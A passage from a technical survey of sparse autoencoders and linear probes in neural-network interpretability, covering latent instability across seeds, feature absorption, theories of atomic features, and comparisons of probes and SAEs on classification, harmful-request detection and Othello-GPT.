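Even if an SAE gives the same latents in every run, they may not be the model's features, because the L1 penalty can consistently favour the wrong latents. In the earlier example of French legal text, the penalty favours one merged latent, with a total activation of 1.41, over separate latents, with a total of 2.

The merged latent isn't always better, because the features sometimes occur apart. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has room for two latents. It can keep both directions, or keep the first and replace the second with the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). On an input of (1, 1), using the diagonal lowers the penalty by 0.59λ. On an input of (0, 1), the closest reconstruction with the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. At λ = 0.1, and with the best possible activations, merging lowers the average loss only if the second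 feature occurs with the first more than about eight times as often as it occurs alone.

Some features never occur alone. Every occurrence of the word "lion" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with L. If "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0) and "lion" adds (0, 1), the second kind of dictionary has no disadvantage:

| Input | Two separate latents | "Lion" latent on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
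| Another L word, (1, 0) | 1 active, total activation 1 | 1 active, total activation 1 |
| "Lion", (1, 1) | 2 active, total activation 2 | 1 active, total activation 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly, but the second is sparser by either measure. An encoder can produce the sparser result by giving the L latent weights of (1, −1), so that its activation is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. The "lion" latent now represents part of the L feature, which leaves the kind of gap that SAEBench's absorption test is designed to detect.

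A larger dictionary can split one latent into several narrower ones. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for mathematics, and a larger one has a separate latent for each branch, such as algebra or geometry. If each new latent includes the mathematics direction, the autoencoder can reconstruct mathematical inputs without the general latent, which may then disappear. Both dictionaries describe the same text, and the researcher has no obvious reason to prefer either one.

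According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) argued from results of this kind that latents are not canonical units of analysis, because they change with dictionary size and latents from different dictionaries can be merged. In the same work, according to Paulo and Belrose, a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions, broke latents down into more specific parts.

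This is strong evidence that latents are not the smallest units, but the model may still have smallest units. If the model represents "French" and "legal text" separately and the SAE has merged them into one latent, a meta-SAE should be able to split that latent.

Absorption probably isn't the main reason for disagreement between seeds, either. Paulo and Belrose point out that training time and the number of active latents don't affect absorption the way they affected overlap. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but researchers had mostly used the test for absorption on the residual stream, and the test may not work well on MLP layers.

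### Random models and random dictionaries

SAEs can also produce sensible-looking latents when there is little to find, which is another reason for doubt. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work on SAEs trained on the activations of transformers with random weights. These transformers had learned nothing, but the SAEs still produced latents with plausible automatic descriptions.

Even in an untrained transformer, each token starts with its own embedding, and the random layers don't completely erase it. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "bank", and a language model given the latent's top examples will correctly describe it as responding to "bank". But the pattern comes from the text, not from anything the transformer learned.

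A good average description score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned features. As a control, researchers can train an SAE in the same way on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the two sets of latents. Latents for single tokens or fragments of words should appear in both. A latent for errors in code, active across many programming languages, would be much harder to get from random weights. The control matters most for latents that respond to patterns of tokens, because these are the easiest to describe.

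One can also keep the trained model and randomise the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues did a simple version of this by scoring random directions in Pythia-70M, and these directions scored much worse than the SAE's latents. A stricter version would freeze the decoder at random directions and train only the encoder, which could still learn a consistent pattern of activity for each latent. If the resulting descriptions and classification scores were nearly as good as an ordinary SAE's, such results would be poor evidence that the ordinary SAE's learned directions mean anything.

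Artificial activations provide another check because their true directions are known. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the same year by Korznikov and colleagues and by Pacela and colleagues in which SAEs failed to recover such directions. Other experiments, including Sharkey's in 2022, had succeeded. The experiments in *Beyond SAEs* suggest why the results differ.

### The case for atomic features

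Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a model has one true set of features. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and prove that, in a strict form, it leaves no freedom in the choice of features. They assume the following:

- Every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, with strengths that are never negative.
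- The directions are different enough that two different combinations of up to K of them never give the same activation, or nearly the same one.
- Every combination of K features occurs on some input, with enough variety in the strengths that no simpler pattern fits them.

Suppose a second dictionary also reproduces every activation exactly and is similarly well-behaved. Peng and colleagues prove that it can't describe all inputs with fewer than K active directions each. If it has fewer than M directions in total, it must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. If it has the same M and K as the original, it contains the same directions, though perhaps in a different order.

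They explain the idea with the example of someone who looks out of the window each day at a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for "sidewalk-tree" would save space, but when a tree stands alone, the speaker has to say "sidewalk-tree without the sidewalk". Similarly, in the earlier calculation with λ = 0.1, merging the features stops helping once they occur apart often enough.

The third assumption is hard to satisfy. With only 1,000 features and K = 3, there are about 166 million combinations, and the theorem requires each of them to occur on some possible input. A combination that includes "lion" but not "starts with L" can't occur on any input. Real SAEs also don't reproduce activations exactly.

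Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, the recovery principle, for dictionaries too small to reconstruct the activations exactly. It applies when training comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, K is suitable, and, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. Under these conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. A third theorem extends this result, with an adjustment, to hierarchies in which one feature always accompanies another.

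These theorems concern dictionaries that may use up to K latents per input, with no benefit from using fewer latents or activating them more weakly, so they don't directly cover L1 training. The L1 penalty falls with every reduction in total activation, which is why absorption lowers the L1 training loss in the "lion" example.

To test the theory's predictions, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a text into a single vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

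If small dictionaries recover the most common true features, larger ones should contain them too. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 had matches at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. This is a stricter test than comparing two sizes, because a latent fails if it has no match at any one of them.

SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share the features common to both. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on five collections and found that pairs shared 26–59% of their latents. For PCA, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%.

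If a general latent splits and disappears because a medium-sized dictionary has room for some of its special cases, it should return once the dictionary is large enough for all the features. In hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, the SAEs with the two largest dictionaries were best at recovering features at every level. In some cases, the general feature became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again.

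These results are hard to reconcile with the view that latents are arbitrary, but they conflict with Paulo and Belrose's findings less than they first appear to. Both studies found partial agreement, and the number of common latents can rise even as their share falls. Paulo and Belrose's 42% of 32,768 latents is about 13,800, while 30% of about 131,000 is roughly 39,000. The two figures come from different models, so they only illustrate the point, but a growing set of common features alongside many unreliable ones would fit both studies.

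Regularities in the text could also produce latents that persist, even in a model with random weights, so persistence still doesn't prove that the features belong to the model. A vector that summarises a whole text may also be easier to divide into stable topics than a token's mid-layer activation in a language model, which has to carry information for later layers as well.

### Replacing the encoder

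The disagreement between runs may partly be a fault of the SAE's encoder, which computes all the latent activations in a single pass. Choi and colleagues replaced it with sparse coding, the older approach in which a search finds the best activations for each input separately. Their method, ConSDL, keeps the dictionary fixed while it looks for the non-negative activations a that minimise

½‖x − Da − c‖² + λΣaⱼ

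Each step of the search moves the activations in the direction that reduces the error, subtracts a small amount for the penalty, and sets negative values to zero. With the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) from earlier, the input (0.8, 0.6) contains only the second feature. If λ = 0.1, the step size is 0.5 and both activations start at zero, the first step of the basic search gives (0.35, 0.45), so the first latent is wrongly active. Further steps correct this, settling at (0, 0.9). ConSDL uses a faster version of the same procedure.

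The remaining error, 0.9 instead of 1, is shrinkage. ConSDL removes it by keeping the same latents active and refitting their strengths without the penalty. It updates the dictionary only after this refit, with a separate penalty for latents that are active together and point in very similar directions. It then repeats the cycle for the next batch.

To see how much the single-pass encoder loses, Choi and colleagues made artificial activations with 768 coordinates and about 60 active features each. They trained ordinary SAEs, froze the decoders and then recomputed the activations by search. For ReLU SAEs and equally common features, they found:

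| True features | Match between learned and true directions | Correlation with true strengths, encoder | Correlation with true strengths, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |

With up to 6,144 features, the dictionary was nearly right and the encoder caused most of the remaining error. With 12,288, the dictionary was wrong, and a better search couldn't fix that. SAEs also did worse when some features were much more common than others. Tests on small, balanced sets of artificial features will therefore give much better results than tests on large, unbalanced ones, and nobody knows which sets are more like a real model.

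ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On activations from two vision models and two language models, its dictionaries agreed between seeds 17.6% better than the average of six kinds of SAE, and its latent activations 35.9% better. Comparing it with an average favors ConSDL, since a researcher would choose the best SAE available.

In the artificial settings, methods that agreed more between seeds also recovered the truth better, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. Researchers can't measure truth in real models, so agreement would be a very useful substitute if the correlation held there. It may not, because Choi and colleagues chose the active features independently of one another, so there were no hierarchies and merging features brought little benefit. When one feature implies another, as "lion" implies "starts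 with L", every run could agree on the same absorbed latent. Bricken and colleagues' objection to iterative search also applies, since such a search might find features that the model's own layers can't read. The gain in agreement on real models is still good evidence that part of the instability comes from the SAE and not from the activations.

### Are the neurons already the features?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned whether models need to be taken apart this way. He had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and others had misread the evidence.

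Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes, which occur in cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

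He proposes that neurons acquire several meanings by "recursive generalization". A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a neuron would instead represent unrelated things because they rarely occur together. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the essay on his blog, thezvi, and includes the example of a neuron that seemed to mix the letters "pr" with some Bengali and with web addresses in Base64, a way of encoding data as text. The Bengali, once translated, and the addresses, once decoded, also contained "pr" words.

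Cammarata's figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. His 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

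Reactions differed widely. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the work as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. Mowshowitz places himself between the two and warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures, presented as a rise, aren't directly comparable.

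Nanda's objection about definitions matters most. Whether the "do it yourself" neuron has one function or two depends on how much a related use can differ from the original before it counts as separate, and the 90% figure depends on that choice. A patient reader can also find a common theme in almost any set of examples after seeing them. The V-shape explanation is stronger than most because it also fits images beyond cats and cars, including ones that should not activate the neuron. A convincing audit would need such tests for a random sample of neurons, with the explanations fixed beforehand. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper.

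In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give separate support for working with neurons. They found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and they built a method for tracing computations through the neurons. Neurons have an advantage here because they are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require training a second network whose latents change with the seed.

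The argument is much weaker for the residual stream. The stream has no privileged basis, so clean neurons wouldn't make its coordinates readable. They might even make superposition in the stream more likely, because by the middle of a large model, far more neurons have written to the stream than it has dimensions. Unless many of those neurons wrote the same features, the stream would have to hold far more features than dimensions.

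Shi and colleagues' rotated features showed that neurons can respond to several things without superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways this can happen, such as when a model represents features nonlinearly. Cammarata's evidence therefore weakens one traditional argument for superposition but doesn't test whether features overlap in the residual stream.

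Using each neuron's output weights as a ready-made dictionary for the residual stream would leave out what the embeddings and attention layers write there, and it wouldn't show which neurons work together to write a single feature. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect one tool to work everywhere. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he regards MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable. For the residual stream, he expects something closer to methods that look for small subspaces instead of single directions. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found would be another reason to use such methods.

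## Blind discovery compared with probing for chosen concepts

Disagreement between seeds matters less to a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. They can collect labelled examples, train a probe, and check its predictions on new text. They can also use the labels to test probes and SAEs on the same task.

### How to train a probe

Suppose we have N activations from one layer, each with a label y that is 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. A probe based on logistic regression computes

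p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where w has one weight for each coordinate of the activation x, b is a bias, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b to minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

If w·x + b is 2, then p is 0.88, and the example adds 0.13 to the sum if the concept is present and 2.13 if it is absent. Each training step moves w along the example's activation by an amount proportional to y − p, which is 0.12 if the concept is present and −0.88 if it is absent. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on w, which makes wrong labels harmful.

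The last term of the loss keeps the weights small, which matters because there are often more coordinates than training examples. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 coordinates, and a linear probe can separate almost any 3,585 points in that space, however we label them. With 1,024 training texts, it could reach 100% training accuracy even on random labels, so we have to judge it by its accuracy on new examples.

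The probing method in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is typical. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran each text through the model and kept the activation of the last token, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens. They tried ten penalty strengths, chose one using validation data, and measured the AUROC on at least 100 test examples.

The probe's learned direction w corresponds to a latent's encoder weights, not its decoder direction. In the earlier example with features along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a probe that detects the first feature and ignores the second needs weights proportional to (1, −4/3). Adding that vector to the stream would differ from adding the first feature.

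### What a probe's score can hide

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be the chosen concept. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind assembled harmful and harmless requests for a March 2025 report, they noticed that only the harmless ones included questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Held-out accuracy would not have revealed this, because the held-out examples had the same flaw.

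Even a probe for the right concept doesn't show that the model uses it. If a property of the text shifts the activation along a direction that no later layer reads, a probe can detect the property perfectly, but erasing it wouldn't change the output. In the neutrino study, the difference between clean and noisy events was easy to read from the direction head's input, but the head made little use of it. Showing that a model uses the information it holds requires an intervention.

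A low score can also mislead, because a linear probe can fail on linearly readable information if researchers choose the wrong concept. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) recount an example from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The first researchers to study it needed nonlinear probes to read the board state. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked if the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The player to move changes every turn, so a direction for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and black has no consistent direction when averaged over moves.

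| | Probe | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Examples with and without the concept, before training | None for training, but some evidence afterwards to name latents |
| What training optimises | Predictions of the label | Reconstruction with few active latents |
| What comes out | One direction and a threshold for one concept | Thousands of directions, most of them unnamed |
| What a null result means | A linear function could not predict this label from these examples | No latent matched; the concept may be absent, spread over many latents or lost in the reconstruction |
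| Typical error | Detecting something that accompanies the concept | Merging, splitting or omitting concepts |

### A concept with 0.1% of the variance

An SAE can miss a concept that a probe detects easily. Suppose the activations have 1,000 standardised coordinates, so their total variance is 1,000. A concept is present in half of the texts, where it moves the activation by 2 along one direction. Its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1, or 0.1% of the total.

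If other features spread each group along this direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold halfway between the groups is two standard deviations from the centre of each. A probe with this threshold classifies about 98% of texts correctly. An SAE that ignores the concept loses only about 0.001 of R². If its R² is 0.80, its unexplained variance is 200 times the concept's variance, so the missing concept can't be detected from the score.

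Whether an L1-trained SAE keeps such a concept also depends on how common it is. Take a concept of strength s that is present in a share q of texts, and ignore the blur and all other latents. If we choose the decoder bias and the latent's activation together to minimise the loss, the best activation when the concept is present is

s − λ/(2(1 − q))

or zero if this is negative. For our concept, with q = 0.5 and s = 2, the latent disappears once λ reaches 2. A concept present in only 1% of texts needs a strength of about 10 to have the same variance, and its latent survives until λ is about 20. With λ = 5, training drops the common, weak concept and keeps the rare, strong one, although each carries 0.1% of the variance.

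### Classifying from a few latents

Sparse probing combines the two methods. The researcher trains an SAE without labels, then uses labels to train a classifier on only k of the SAE's latents. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the k latents with the largest absolute difference in average activation between examples with and without the concept, then trained logistic regression on them. A high score at k = 1 means that a single latent tracks the concept. If the score is low at k = 1 but high at k = 20, the information is spread over several latents.

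This ranking favours latents with large activations. A latent that averages 10 with the concept and 9 without it ranks above one that averages 0.8 with it and 0 without it, even if the second separates the examples better. Smith and colleagues also tried choosing latents with an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights and got similar results.

The latents can't contain more information than the activations they come from, but a classifier on the latents can beat a linear probe on the activations because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear. Shi and colleagues' case of two features sharing one dimension is an example. Experiments are needed to show whether this advantage outweighs the information the SAE loses.

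### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and happy tweets. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best, and used public JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. Their sparse probes each used 16 or 128 latents. They compared these with logistic regression on raw activations, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

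They measured whether SAEs would help someone who already had the other methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

They expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, where a probe on thousands of raw coordinates might overfit:

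| Condition | Design | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets, each with 300 altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

Wrong labels also corrupt the validation data, and shifted test data differ from the validation data, so in those two conditions the team compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. In the other conditions, the selection procedure may have put SAEs at a slight disadvantage, because having more options makes it more likely that the chosen method did well on the validation data by luck. But SAE probes also did worse when the team compared the best one directly with the best baseline.

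The distribution shifts included translating text into another language. The latent for the English phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original task but only 0.64 on French text. The team also had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the least relevant. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents explain only part of the failure, and some of the relevant latents were too narrow.

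One result was more favourable to SAEs. A latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, an established collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Three large language models relabelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the original label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent matched the majority vote more often than logistic regression did, which makes sense because the SAE was trained without the faulty labels. But the two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the rest.

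Weak baselines can easily make SAEs look better than they are. In a test on 60 of the datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of them when both used only the last token. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%. The team then added a baseline probe that learned which tokens to attend to, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. A follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that early gains repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline.

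### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. This is a harder test of generalisation than most of the 113 tasks. They labelled requests by what the user wanted, so a harmful request was still labelled harmful even if a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training) got the model to answer it. They also created harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one asking only how many words a harmful text contained.

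Linear probes on the residual stream, trained on 4,046 examples, had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training data and 1,014 validation examples. Their AUROC was above 0.999 on a further 3,850 examples from other datasets, which included jailbreaks and harmless disguises that had not appeared in training.

No single SAE latent could fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on data like the training set but clearly worse on the new distribution. The SAEs' training data did not include Gemma's own chat replies, and Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs therefore lacked features specific to chat. Further training on chats closed only about half of the gap.

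They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new distribution. With the chat-trained SAEs, the drops were 0.002 and 0.039. A probe can often rely on any of several cues while they all agree, so losing one may only lower the score when the others stop working. This would explain the difference. The results show that a reconstruction can omit something important with little effect on ordinary test scores.

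Smith and colleagues noticed the question-mark problem by looking at the SAE latents that best separated the two groups, and they fixed it before training the final probes. The SAEs therefore contributed to the probes' excellent scores. But an ordinary probe might also have revealed the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues had used a latent for punctuation to find a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text more often ended with a full stop. They then showed that they could have found the flaw by running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active.

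After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to doing work that the team can test on concrete tasks.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing is a poor test of SAEs. He argued that it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, so even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier generalise. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and say they are no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new distributions. Harmful intent might depend on many concepts, or on where the labellers drew the line.

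The objection explains why sparse probes might not win, but not why the reconstructions lose information, since the classifier in that experiment could use everything the SAE had kept. Marks would consider the test fairer if people could accept or reject latents based on what they understand about them. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small, automated version of this by removing irrelevant latents, and it helped only modestly.

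### Detecting 500 concepts in AxBench

AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's output towards them. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the detection part. For each of 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues generated texts with and without the concept and compared how well different methods detected it. Many of these methods used Gemma-2-2B's activations. Four baselines beat the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present. The texts were artificial, but the result agrees with the tests on existing datasets.

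The SAE's poor results in AxBench may come partly from the choice of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited the steering part with Gemma-2-9B. They used posts that users had tagged on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treated each latent as a probe that predicts a topic when the latent is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and chose the latents whose predictions best matched the tags.

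With latents chosen this way, steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but remained worse than prompting. The dictionary was therefore better at steering than it had seemed from its automatic names. The same has not been tested for detection, and choosing latents from labelled posts gives up the advantage of not needing labels.

### Othello, layer by layer

Du and colleagues compared the methods on an eight-layer Othello-GPT with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict whether each square was empty or held the player's or the opponent's disc, and the probes' accuracy rose with depth. They also trained L1 SAEs with ten seeds and tallied which squares the best latents could classify. In the first layer, these were mainly corners and edges, while central squares became more prominent in layers 2 and 4.

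Du and colleagues then looked for latents that tracked stable discs, meaning discs that no later move can flip. The highest AUROC for any one square was 0.88 in layer 1, 0.95 in layer 2 and 0.90 in layer 4, and all of these top scores were for corner squares. A disc in a corner is always stable, so the latents may have detected only whether the corner was occupied. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stability latents may reflect simpler patterns of edges and corners. The results also varied between seeds.

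Du and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that SAEs reveal more distinct and disentangled features than probes do, because they tested the two methods differently. They judged the SAEs by the AUROC of individual latents, but for the probes they counted MLP neurons whose weights resembled the probe's. They also trained no probe for stability, a concept they had chosen in advance. The study does show how SAE latents change with depth.

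An earlier report by Robert Aizi is less encouraging for blind discovery. It found that SAEs recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. Linear probes can read the board from this kind of model, so most of the features the SAEs missed were probably present in its activations.

### Why both can fail on new combinations

Both methods can fail when familiar concepts appear in combinations that were absent from the training data. For example, suppose three features point along the arrows from the first section, 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each has strength 1 when active. Suppose also that the training data contain the first feature with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third.

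We train a probe for the first feature. The first pair sums to the opposite of the third arrow, and the second pair sums to the opposite of the first. The line midway between these two points separates them, but the activation for the missing pair lies exactly on that line, so the probe's output does not indicate whether the first feature is present.

An SAE can reconstruct the training data with one latent per pair, which is sparser than using one per feature. On the new pair, both latents have a weighted sum of −1/2, so ReLU sets both to zero. A search that is given the three arrows and allows at most two active features has only one solution, the first and third features, each with strength 1.

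Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study this problem at larger scale and point out that a model can represent concepts linearly even when no linear function can read them back. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, they estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. These estimates are rough because they set unknown constants in the formulas to 1.

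The experiments with artificial activations tested whether each method could tell if one concept's strength exceeded 0.5, using test data with combinations withheld from training. A search with the true directions reached an accuracy of about 0.97, even with 10,000 concepts. A second method learned dictionaries by alternating between searching for activations and updating the directions. It reached 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With 10,000 concepts, it no longer learned good directions and did worse than the probe. Classifiers on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

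To find the source of the failure, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search. This hardly helped, because the dictionary's directions were wrong. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, found that a search greatly improved SAEs with up to 6,144 artificial features. Crowding may explain the difference, since Choi and colleagues had about 60 active features in 768 dimensions, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues had 10 in only 47 in one of their main settings. When Choi and colleagues added enough features, their dictionaries failed too.

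The evidence from real models is much weaker. On eight text-classification datasets, Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured these average accuracies:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Search with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, the search clearly beat the SAE, but its lead over raw activations was below 0.2 percentage points on both models. None of these datasets withholds combinations of concepts, so the result doesn't test the failure the theory describes. The DeepMind probes also kept working on new jailbreaks, which suggests that linear probes don't always fail when a concept appears in unfamiliar contexts.

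If the labels cover every important concept, they can also determine the structure of the autoencoder. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) gave each chosen concept its own block of ten latents and trained on about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They could then change a character's hair from brown to blond in combinations of concepts missing from the training data. They checked more than 50 images by eye, and the change worked every time, although it sometimes altered other parts of the image. They note that hair colour may be an easy case. This kind of method also can't find concepts missing from the chosen list.

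### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the disappointing results for SAEs all come from tasks where the researcher specifies a concept and the method has to detect it or act on it. Probes and prompting are good at these tasks. They argue that SAEs are most useful when the researcher has a question but doesn't know which concept answers it. The concept can be a familiar one. For example, someone studying headlines knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks.

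An unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection, because researchers can check a discovery without using the latent again. For example, if a latent leads a researcher to suspect that surprising headlines get more clicks, the researcher can label headlines for surprise and test the idea directly. When a latent is used as a detector, no second step catches its errors.

A latent can help people discover a concept if the texts that activate it consistently share that concept, but to detect the concept well, it must also activate on most texts that contain it. Suppose a latent is active on 30% of the texts with a concept and on no others. Its AUROC is only (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65, so it is a poor detector. But every text that activates it contains the concept, so someone reading those texts could easily identify the concept, then label more data and train a probe.

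Whether researchers chose the concepts in advance explains most of the comparison results. SAEs did worse than probes on the 113 datasets, on harmful intent and in AxBench, where researchers had chosen the concepts. SAEs helped reveal question marks, punctuation and faulty grammar labels that nobody was looking for. Peng and colleagues also cite work on generating hypotheses about text, in which an SAE-based method outperformed topic models and prompting. They don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen's steering results would contradict that claim.

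But a blind search can only find what is in the dictionary. If an SAE has no good latent for a concept that researchers chose, someone searching without that concept in mind won't find one either. In DeepMind's experiment, a person reading individual latents would have found no single one that captured harmful intent. Aizi's search found 9 board-state features out of 180. Tests on known concepts therefore also measure how much a blind search is likely to miss, so these failures matter for discovery despite Peng and colleagues' distinction. An SAE with an incomplete dictionary can still produce useful findings, but the lack of a latent for a concept is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

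Researchers might also have made some of these discoveries with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the punctuation flaw and the faulty CoLA labels by looking at SAE latents, but later found that they could also reveal them with logistic regression. By then they knew what to look for, so this doesn't show that they would have noticed either problem without the SAE. An SAE also gives researchers many separate latents to examine instead of a probe's single direction.

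Marks describes a use that is neither blind discovery nor probing. Suppose a classifier of people's professions relies on gender. We know gender is the problem, but we can't train a probe for it because we have no data that separate gender from profession. If an SAE has latents for gender, a person can recognise them and switch them off. Another researcher replied that they doubted this would come up often, since anyone willing to work on interpretability could put the same effort into collecting the missing data. Marks also acknowledges that deleting gendered words works well on the professions task, which makes the SAE's success there less impressive.

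## Discoveries made without choosing the concept

In Marks's example, the researcher already knows that gender is the problem. Several studies since 2025 have tested whether a blind search can find a concept nobody had in mind. Some looked for something new, while others hid a known answer and checked whether the search found it.

### Hypotheses about text

Rajiv Movva and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to look for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how much engagement a headline gets or which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to. They trained an SAE on vectors that represent the texts, selected latents that predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. They did not use the outcome to train the SAE, and they did not list any concepts beforehand.

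Peng and colleagues list some of the concepts these SAEs learned. The concepts from headlines include protests, economic inequality and cats. Those from Congress include tax cuts for the wealthy, criticism of Congress for failing to act, North Dakota, and people named Katie or Kathryn.

A word count could have found North Dakota and Katie. It would have had more trouble with criticism of inaction, which one speaker expresses by calling for less rhetoric and another by complaining about kicking the can down the road. An SAE is more useful for concepts like this, which people express in many different words.

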